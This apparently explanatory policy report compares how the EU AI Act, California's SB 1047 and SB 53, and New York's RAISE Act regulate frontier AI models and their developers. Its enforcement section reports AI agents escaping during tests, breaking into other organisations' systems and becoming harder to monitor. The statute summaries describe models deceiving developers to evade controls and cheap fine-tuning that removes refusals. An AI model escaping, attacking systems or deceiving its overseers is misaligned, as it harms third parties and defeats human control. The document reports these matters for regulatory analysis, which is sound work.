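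Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission counted 26 companies among the first signatories. By August 2026, the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page had shrunk to 21. It includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with smaller firms that may never build a systemic-risk model. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code restricts innovation, and no major Chinese developer is on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55 for any covered model they place on the EU market, but they aren't committed to the code's particular tests.

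### When someone changes the model

Developers keep changing their models after the first training run. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines count everything the original provider does to a model, from the start of its large pre-training run onward, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that these changes never create a new model, however much compute they take. A provider therefore can't escape its duties by fine-tuning a model and renaming it.

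A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as a sign of significant change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The Commission did not think every firm that modifies a model should count as a new provider. Thousands of firms fine-tune models for their own customers, and most of them change little that matters to regulators. Compute again serves as a rough measure that a firm can check in advance. The threshold is a proportion of the original model's training compute, because extra training that transforms a small model may barely affect a huge one. A firm that exceeds the threshold has duties only for its modification, so it can add to the original documentation without having to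 reconstruct the original training run.

Developers rarely publish a model's training compute, so the modifier often cannot know or estimate the original model's figure. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the modifier then uses a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model. For other general-purpose models, Freshfields gives the substitute as a third of 10^23 FLOP.

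For the invented model, a third of the actual training compute is about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, while the substitute threshold is only 3.3 × 10^24. A modifier that does not know the model's training compute therefore faces a threshold about 40 times lower than one that does. Developers of very large models could spare their customers this problem by disclosing their training compute.

But hardly any fine-tuning uses close to a third of a leading model's training compute. A small amount can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, which may increase its systemic risk more than a much larger run that trains it on Portuguese law. Since the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that the smaller change was significant. Scaffolding is harder to cover with this threshold because it uses no training compute and does not modify the model.

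The code partly fills this gap by putting more responsibility on the original developer, whose safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning. That standard is difficult to meet for a model whose weights anyone can download.

A company can also become a model's provider without changing the model. PPC Land notes that a model's developer keeps its duties when others build on the model, unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. In that case, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU takes on the provider's duties for the model too, even though it may know little about how the model was trained.

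### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had four main powers over providers of general-purpose models:

- **Requests for information (Article 91).** It can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and anything else it needs to check compliance.
- **Evaluations (Article 92).** The AI Office can test a model if the information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It can ask for access through an API or by other technical means, including source code.
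- **Corrective measures (Article 93).** The Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Fines (Article 101).** Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies. That is less than half the maximum for a prohibited practice, but a provider can incur it for refusing access or giving misleading answers as well as for breaching its duties.

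Recalling a model could be difficult. The Act defines "recall" and "withdrawal" only for AI systems. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can switch it off for customers in the EU, which would also disable products that other companies have built on it. But nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents AI companies in the EU. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access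 they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. When asked in September about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) observed in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

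OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission's further questions included how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about compute and test results, since the strictest duties currently depend on what providers declare about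 themselves.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not announced any fine, or any order to restrict or recall a model, under these powers.

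The companies have a serious legal defence. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model is on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for these agents to get out. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 strengthens the Commission's case because it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its use. The code also supports the Commission, since it applies before release and both companies signed it, but a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's scope.

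The outcome may depend on which models escaped. If one was a further-trained version of a model already on sale, the Commission can argue from its own guidelines that it was the same model, so it was on the market and the exclusion does not cover it. If it came from a new pre-training run, the companies have the stronger case. A ruling in their favour would let a developer keep its most capable model inside the company without any Article 55 duties for it, at least if its internal use was not essential to a product for customers and did not affect people's rights.

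## How did California's SB 1047 attach duties to the model?

Under EU law, a developer may have almost no duties for a model that it never puts on the market. California's SB 1047 would have closed much of that gap, because its first duties began before training and later ones applied to a company's own use of its model. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and the legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. Of the four laws compared here, SB 1047 focused most on the model as the thing to regulate.

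### Which models the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". A model could qualify in either of two ways:

- A developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million.
- A developer made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million.

Developers had to calculate the cost of training from average cloud prices when training began, even if they owned their chips, so the bill's scope depended on rental prices. At the speed in the European Commission's example, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million H100 chip-hours. It costs more than $100 million only if an H100 rents for more than about $1.78 an hour. The hypothetical model from the first section, which used 4 × 10^26 operations, would qualify at any price above about 45 cents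 an hour.

The bill's "developer" was whoever initially trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the second pair of thresholds. The compute threshold for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 operations, is 7.5% of the invented model's original training compute, whereas the Commission treats using a third of the original compute as a sign of a significant change. A company that fine-tuned the invented model with 5 × 10^25 operations, spending more than $10 million, would have become a developer in California but probably not a provider in the EU.

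Like the EU Act, the final bill did not define a model. It defined "artificial intelligence" as a machine-based *system* that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence an environment. An earlier draft defined an "artificial intelligence model" in almost the same words. *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047* (Howard, 2024) traced the wording to older definitions, all written for systems. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, had already argued that a model fresh from pre-training only predicts missing words and influences nothing, so it might fall outside the bill. The final text weakened this argument by defining AI in general. A court would probably have rejected the argument anyway, because a compute threshold for training makes little sense if the bill doesn't cover trained models.

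### How a law about models reached systems

Much of the bill's reach came from another term, "covered model derivative". Derivatives included exact copies of a covered model, copies changed after training by means other than fine-tuning, some fine-tuned copies, and "a copy of a covered model that has been combined with other software".

That last clause describes nearly every AI system built on a large model. If the model inside ChatGPT were a covered model, ChatGPT would contain a derivative. So would a bank's chatbot built on the same model, and the network-hacking assistant that the start-up in the earlier example builds on a licensed model. The bill also required developers to plan tests for "post-training modifications", which included giving a model tools or data, removing its safeguards and building it into other software.

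The bill therefore covered a system only because of the model inside it, regardless of the system's own purpose or abilities. It would not have covered an agent made from several smaller models, even if that agent could do more damage than a chatbot with one covered model. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard suggested regulating "covered systems" instead and adding up the compute of all the models in each. The legislature did not adopt the idea.

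The duties would have stayed with the model's developer. The start-up would have had no duties under the bill, though ordinary negligence law would still have applied to it. The EU's code of practice also requires the original developer to consider what others will build, but only if the developer signs the code. SB 1047 would have made this a legal duty for every developer of a covered model.

The bill limited that responsibility by the kind of harm involved. It was concerned with "critical harm":

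- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

SB 1047 did not count harm from a model combined with other software as a critical harm if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause it. For example, a program that runs a chemical plant might use a covered model only to write error messages. If the program opened the wrong valve and killed hundreds of people, the model's developer would not have caused a critical harm. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

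Earlier drafts of SB 1047 exempted derivatives from most of the duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noticed that a developer could copy its own model onto different hardware, call the copy a derivative and avoid the law. Its amendments made developers responsible for both the original and the copy.

The final wording still contained what looks like a drafting mistake. A fine-tuned copy was a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations *and* cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes cheap fine-tuning, including most fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. Supporters clearly understood the bill differently. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, with no minimum cost. A judge might have included cheap fine-tunes, because the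 bill told courts to interpret it liberally, but a developer facing a large penalty would surely have argued against that reading.

### Duties before training

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers. The developer also had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. The shutdown requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

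The bill did not define control. A model on the developer's own servers is clearly under its control, but it is less clear whether the developer controls a copy that a cloud company runs under licence. The developer also had to consider the damage a shutdown could do, for example to a power company that depended on the model.

The other main requirement was a written safety and security protocol. It had to explain how the developer would test the model and its derivatives for the risk of critical harm, how those tests would account for later modifications, and when the developer would order a shutdown. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of following the protocol. It also had to publish a copy, with redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information.

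An earlier draft let developers claim an exemption if they could show, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model that does not yet exist. The committee removed the exemption, and the final bill required developers to have a testing procedure before training and to assess the model before using or releasing it. A ban on superintelligence would face the same difficulty if it required developers to prove in advance what a training run would produce.

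### Duties before use and afterwards

The developer had to meet the next duties before using the model for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance, or making it available to others. Until then, even its own engineers could not use the model to write the company's software. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to add safeguards and to make harmful actions traceable to the model.

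The bill then prohibited any such use or release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This went further than Article 5 of the EU Act, which prohibits particular practices rather than the use of a model that is dangerous in general. A developer could still train a model that was good at designing viruses and keep testing it without breaching this prohibition.

A weaker duty applied to training. The protocol had to set out protections that would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid *producing* a model with an unreasonable risk. This duty is closer to a limit on development than anything in Article 5, but a court would have had to decide how much care is reasonable when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

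Once the model was in use, the developer had to review its safeguards every year and send the state's Attorney General regular statements of compliance. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor each year. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) points out that proposals of this kind depend on having enough auditors with the capacity and access to examine frontier AI.

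Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Such an incident could be the theft of model weights, a serious failure of controls or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The duty did not exclude incidents during testing, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic may now rely on such an exclusion in the EU.

The main penalty also depended on the model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For a $400 million training run, that is up to $40 million for the first violation and $120 million for a later one. EU fines depend on the company's turnover, so a company with high turnover and a relatively cheap model could face a larger fine under EU law than it would have under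 SB 1047. But California could also have sought damages, which might have been far larger than the penalty.

A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider the quality of its protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) welcomed this link between liability and the quality of a company's safety plan. It judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but worried that the Attorney General could still ask a court to intervene before any harm had occurred.

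### Duties on computing clusters

The bill put separate duties on companies that operated large computing clusters. A cluster qualified if it had fast internal connections, could be used to train AI and had a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, or fewer if lower-precision calculations are counted.

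When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid and what business purpose it had;
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model;
- keep its internet addresses and access times, and maintain records for seven years;
- be able to shut down any of the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

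Here the duty-holder had neither trained the model nor built a product on it. The threshold still came from the definition of a covered model, but a customer's use of rented computers triggered the duties. The rules gave the state a source of information about training runs besides developers' own declarations. They did not apply to a company that trained on its own chips, since it had no customer, though that company would owe a developer's duties.

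The shutdown requirement did not require developers to stop copies of their models that they no longer controlled. The cluster rules also partly filled this gap by requiring cluster operators to be able to stop copies running on their machines for large enough customers, but neither rule covered copies that other people ran on their own computers.

### Who answers for open weights?

Much of the opposition concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in Fortune (2024) that the bill would penalise developers and stifle open-source work. The AI researcher Andrew Ng objected in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that builders of large models could be liable for what someone else did with them. The Chamber of Commerce thought liability should rest with the user who intended the harm.

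Howard's argument, which addressed the June draft, was more detailed. He wrote that a model's weights are only numbers and cause no harm until someone runs them in a system. A company can monitor a system and put people in charge of it, but it can't do either for weights on a stranger's computer. It also can't make safeguards in the weights permanent. Howard gave the example of a fine-tuned version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 72B, which took about 0.03% of the original training time to make. The original model repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and on the detention of Uyghurs, but the fine-tuned version gave quite different answers. Howard concluded that developers could never release a model if they had to show that nobody could make it dangerous.

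The bill's supporters had good answers to parts of this. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Wiener pointed to two changes made in response to the open-source community: the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, and wording that limited key duties to models the developer controlled. Later amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Li in *Dear Fei-Fei* that developers only had to put reasonable safeguards in place against a few very serious harms, not predict every use of a model.

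These changes largely answer Li's objection to the shutdown requirement, which was that companies would hesitate to build on models that their developers could switch off. A company running downloaded weights on its own computers did not face that risk, and a company that rents access to a model already depends on the developer to keep it running.

Howard's argument is stronger against the prohibition on release. Suppose tests show that someone could remove a model's refusals for a few hundred dollars, and that the model could then help an amateur make a biological weapon. A careful developer might be able to offer that model through an API with filters and monitoring, but publishing the weights would probably create an unreasonable risk. The bill would therefore have effectively banned the open release of such models.

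Many supporters would say that was the bill's purpose. Howard conceded that regulating only systems would not stop a malicious user from causing harm with a released model. He called the choice between control and access a question of values. But the choice also depends on facts about the model, and the bill at least applied the prohibition only to models that posed an unreasonable risk of enormous damage.

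The extent of the developer's responsibility for other people's fine-tuning is harder to defend. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures cited by the Assembly committee, but its guidance suggested that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens could begin to change a model's behaviour. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against all fine-tuning up to nearly a third of the bill's 10^26 threshold. The later change to a reasonable care standard made the duty possible to meet, but did not specify how much tampering a developer had to expect.

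### Thresholds that age

The Assembly committee recognised that the compute threshold could become too high or too low. Better data and designs might make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, or models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless and the state would waste time on them while much larger models appeared.

The bill therefore let California's Government Operations Agency change the two compute thresholds, with annual updates due from 2027. The agency could not change the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation. Zvi Mowshowitz strongly supported the bill, and in *Guide to SB 1047*, his detailed reading of the near-final text, he expected 10^26 operations to cost less than $100 million by 2027. If he was right, the agency could from then on narrow the bill by raising the compute threshold, but it could not broaden the bill by lowering it, because the additional models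 would cost too little to be covered.

This assured small firms that the agency could not bring them under the law later. Anthropic also thought the thresholds would largely exempt smaller developers. The drawback was that falling chip prices would have steadily removed models from the bill's scope, even if they were just as capable as those it once covered. EU law is more flexible because the Commission can add individual models that fall below the law's compute threshold.

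### Does the veto support regulating systems?

Before it reached Newsom, the bill had divided both politicians and AI researchers. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress had urged a veto, while Yoshua Bengio (2024), one of the most cited researchers in AI, called the bill reasonable and technically sound. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe but rejected the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models.

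Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. KQED reported that Wiener defended the bill by arguing that people already try to attack power grids and build chemical weapons, and that large models could make this easier. That is a reason to regulate large models, but it does not address Newsom's concern about smaller ones.

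Newsom was right that a threshold based on size can miss dangerous models, but the remedy is a better measure of capability. A small model trained on biological data might help someone design a pathogen, whether it is released as bare weights or inside a finished product. A law that regulated systems would also miss it if it counted only compute.

An early draft of SB 1047 tried to address this. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis, the draft covered models above a compute threshold and also models that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as one above it. Legislators later dropped the performance test and added the dollar amounts, which made it easier for companies to know whether the bill covered them but made the bill more vulnerable to Newsom's criticism.

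Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone used a system in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is an argument for regulating systems by their use, as the EU does with recruitment software. Mowshowitz replied that the bill restricted only the release of a model that was not safe in general, and did not restrict functions.

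Mowshowitz's argument is more convincing for the harms the bill was meant to prevent. A general chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent might handle no sensitive data and make no critical decisions, so a rule about high-risk settings could fail to cover it. Stolen weights are just as dangerous if their owner had been using them to summarise emails. Newsom's description also omits that the bill used compute to determine which developers had to assess their models, but based its prohibition on risk.

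Deployment matters more when a model can act on its own. An agent with access to a power grid's controls can do things the same model cannot do as a summariser. SB 1047 covered both as derivatives, and the developer needed the same yearly audit whichever one it sold. Newsom's point is a fair reason to require more of the developer, or of the company deploying the agent, when a system has dangerous access, but not a good reason to leave the model unregulated until someone deploys it.

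### What survived

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, led by Li and others, to recommend a different approach. The principles in the group's draft report closely resembled the bill he had rejected, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). Wiener then put several of the report's ideas into SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025.

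SB 53 kept several parts of SB 1047, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that the shutdown requirement, the duties before training, the annual audits, the 72-hour deadline and the penalties based on training cost were removed. SB 53 also does not prohibit releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it dropped the duties on cluster operators.

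SB 53 also dropped the clause that treated a model combined with other software as a derivative, but it kept the clause's limit in slightly different words. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, the risks that developers must consider exclude harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

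## How do California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act attach duties to the company?

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 uses the threshold of 10^26 training operations to determine which developers the law covers, and its heaviest duties concern how the company as a whole manages risk. New York's RAISE Act was originally much closer to SB 1047, but legislators rewrote it in early 2026 to follow California's law.

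### How a model selects a company

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), reaches companies through four definitions:

1. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
2. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
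3. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has started to, and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it.
4. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The first definition excludes the enormous model that can only forecast the weather. SB 1047 had no test of generality and would have covered that model if its training had cost enough. SB 53 also defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of machine-based system, in nearly the same words that Howard criticised in a draft of SB 1047. This wording blurs the distinction between model and system, but the distinction matters less than in the EU because SB 53 has no separate rules for systems.

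The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company that pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model. A bank that fine-tunes the invented model from the first section with very little compute probably does not become a frontier developer, because the third definition depends on the compute the company itself has used or intends to use.

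A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run, before there are any test results. But starting another run changes very little for a company that already has a frontier model and $500 million in revenue, because it is already a large frontier developer.

Revenue determines which frontier developers carry the heavier duties. The figure counts revenue from all sources, not only AI, and includes the revenue of affiliates, such as any company under common control. If an oil company with $50 billion in sales owns a small laboratory that trains a frontier model, the laboratory is a large frontier developer. Falling chip prices would have narrowed SB 1047's scope, but they widen SB 53's because more companies can afford 10^26 operations.

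But a company's revenue may have little to do with how capable its models are. A laboratory that raised $10 billion from investors, trained a model with 10^27 operations and sold nothing would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would have very few duties to the state. This gap matters to anyone worried about superintelligence, since a company trying to build it directly might not sell products along the way.

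The legislature said it wanted to watch the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That reason does not apply to the laboratory with no sales, which would be at the frontier. The legislature also found that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that California may then need another law. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, so that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" companies. A laboratory with $10 billion in the bank is surely well resourced, but the legislature would have to pass any change the department recommended.

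### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of SB 53's duties refer to "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

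- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The words about human oversight seem to exclude an attack on a power grid in which a human hacker supervises the frontier model at every step, even if the blackout kills hundreds of people. The risk counts if the model attacks the grid on its own. SB 1047 covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure whether or not a person was directing them, as does the EU's code of practice.

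Like SB 1047, SB 53 also excludes information that people could find elsewhere in a similar form, but SB 53 doesn't count foundation models as sources. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's instructions for making a nerve agent by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions.

The definition includes loss of control regardless of how capable the model is. An escaped superintelligent model would qualify, and so would a much weaker one, if the risk of mass harm was foreseeable. Companies must assess and describe this risk, but the definition does not prohibit them from taking it.

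### Duties about the company and duties about a model

SB 53 imposes two kinds of duties. Some concern how a company runs itself and apply whether or not it is about to release anything. Others are triggered by an event involving a particular model.

| Duty | Concerns | Who owes it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" | The company | Large frontier developers | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days |
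| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | The company's use of its models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Protect whistleblowers | The company | All frontier developers; an anonymous channel only for large ones | At all times |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The company | All frontier developers | At all times |
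| Publish a transparency report | A model | All frontier developers; risk summaries only for large ones | By the time of release |
| Report a critical safety incident | A model | All frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The framework, which is the core of SB 53, must cover ten topics, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it uses outside assessors and how its internal governance makes sure staff follow the rules. The company must also describe how it protects unreleased model weights from theft by outsiders or its own staff. The EU's code describes the kind of attacker that a signatory's security must withstand, but SB 53 sets no minimum for security or any other topic.

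However, a large developer must comply with whatever it has written. If a company's framework rules out releasing any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company breaks the law by releasing one. A competitor that never made the promise can release an identical model without breaking this part of the law, so SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less or promise vaguely. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. On the face of it, a company could loosen a commitment, release a model the next day and explain the change almost a month later.

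The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish such an employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An engineer who only makes training runs faster may fall outside this group, though California's general whistleblower law still applies. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, update them monthly on their reports, and inform officers and directors about the reports every quarter.

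A developer must publish the transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. Smaller frontier developers need only list a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Many companies would publish this anyway. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

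Suppose a large developer gives its model powerful new hacking tools without changing the weights. SB 53 does not specify whether this counts as a substantial modification. The company must explain in its framework how it decides, so the answer depends largely on its own criteria.

### Which incidents a company must report

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
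- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the behaviour.

If a foreign intelligence service copied the invented model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to death or injury. Under the EU's code and SB 1047, the theft itself could be reportable.

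An escape during testing, like those that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, could also go unreported in California. If a model broke into another company's computers and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report it only if the damage reached catastrophic scale or the model had deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes. A model that simply found and used an open network connection would probably not count as deceiving its developer in that way.

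Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public can submit them too. The public records act does not cover these reports, so outsiders will mostly learn about incidents from the anonymised summaries that the office must produce each year from January 2027.

SB 53 sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can seek them. They apply only to large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in revenue, so the maximum for a single violation is always less than 0.2% of the company's revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine for breaching its rules on general-purpose models would be about $300 million. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and disclose incidents under SB 53, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

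### The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed

New York's original bill resembled SB 1047 without the duties before training. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the legislature passed in June 2025, covered two kinds of model:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million;
- a model made from one of those by "knowledge distillation", at a compute cost above $5 million.

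In distillation, developers train a smaller model on a larger model's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. This seriously weakens any compute threshold, because the smaller model can be far below the threshold and still perform well. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, $5 million pays for about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The clause was narrower than it looks because the duties fell only on a "large developer", meaning a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. A start-up that distilled someone else's model for $6 million would have had no duties, so the clause would mainly have applied to the smaller models of companies the bill already covered. But the threshold was based on spending rather than sales, so the laboratory with $10 billion from investors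 and no customers would have been a large developer.

The bill required large developers to write a safety and security protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place, and record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also prohibited them from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from serious crimes by a model acting alone. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The Attorney General could have asked a court to order a company to stop, and sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

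The RAISE Act's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, argued that the danger was close. A New York State Senate page on the bill cites OpenAI's finding that its latest model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices reproduce a known biological threat.

An earlier version of the bill also required large developers to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

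### Signed in December, replaced in March

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, only after the legislature agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". Caitlin Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

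The text that Hochul signed did not contain those changes. Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026), a summary from 9 January, still lists the $100 million compute test and the prohibition on deployment. The signed act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law, and Hochul signed the amendment eight days later. If the act is read literally, New York may have prohibited the deployment of unreasonably dangerous models for about a week.

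The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced the whole original article with a version of California's law, effective from 1 January 2027. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other places model their rules on California's.

| | RAISE bill, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
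| Covered model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | Foundation model above 10^26 operations | Foundation model above 10^26 operations |
| Company with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $500 million in revenue |
| Model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No release or ordinary internal use | No prohibition | No prohibition |
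| Stolen weights | Reportable if the theft shows increased risk | Reportable if someone dies or is injured | Reportable if someone dies or is injured |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Highest penalty for breaching the main duties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | None | None | Yes |

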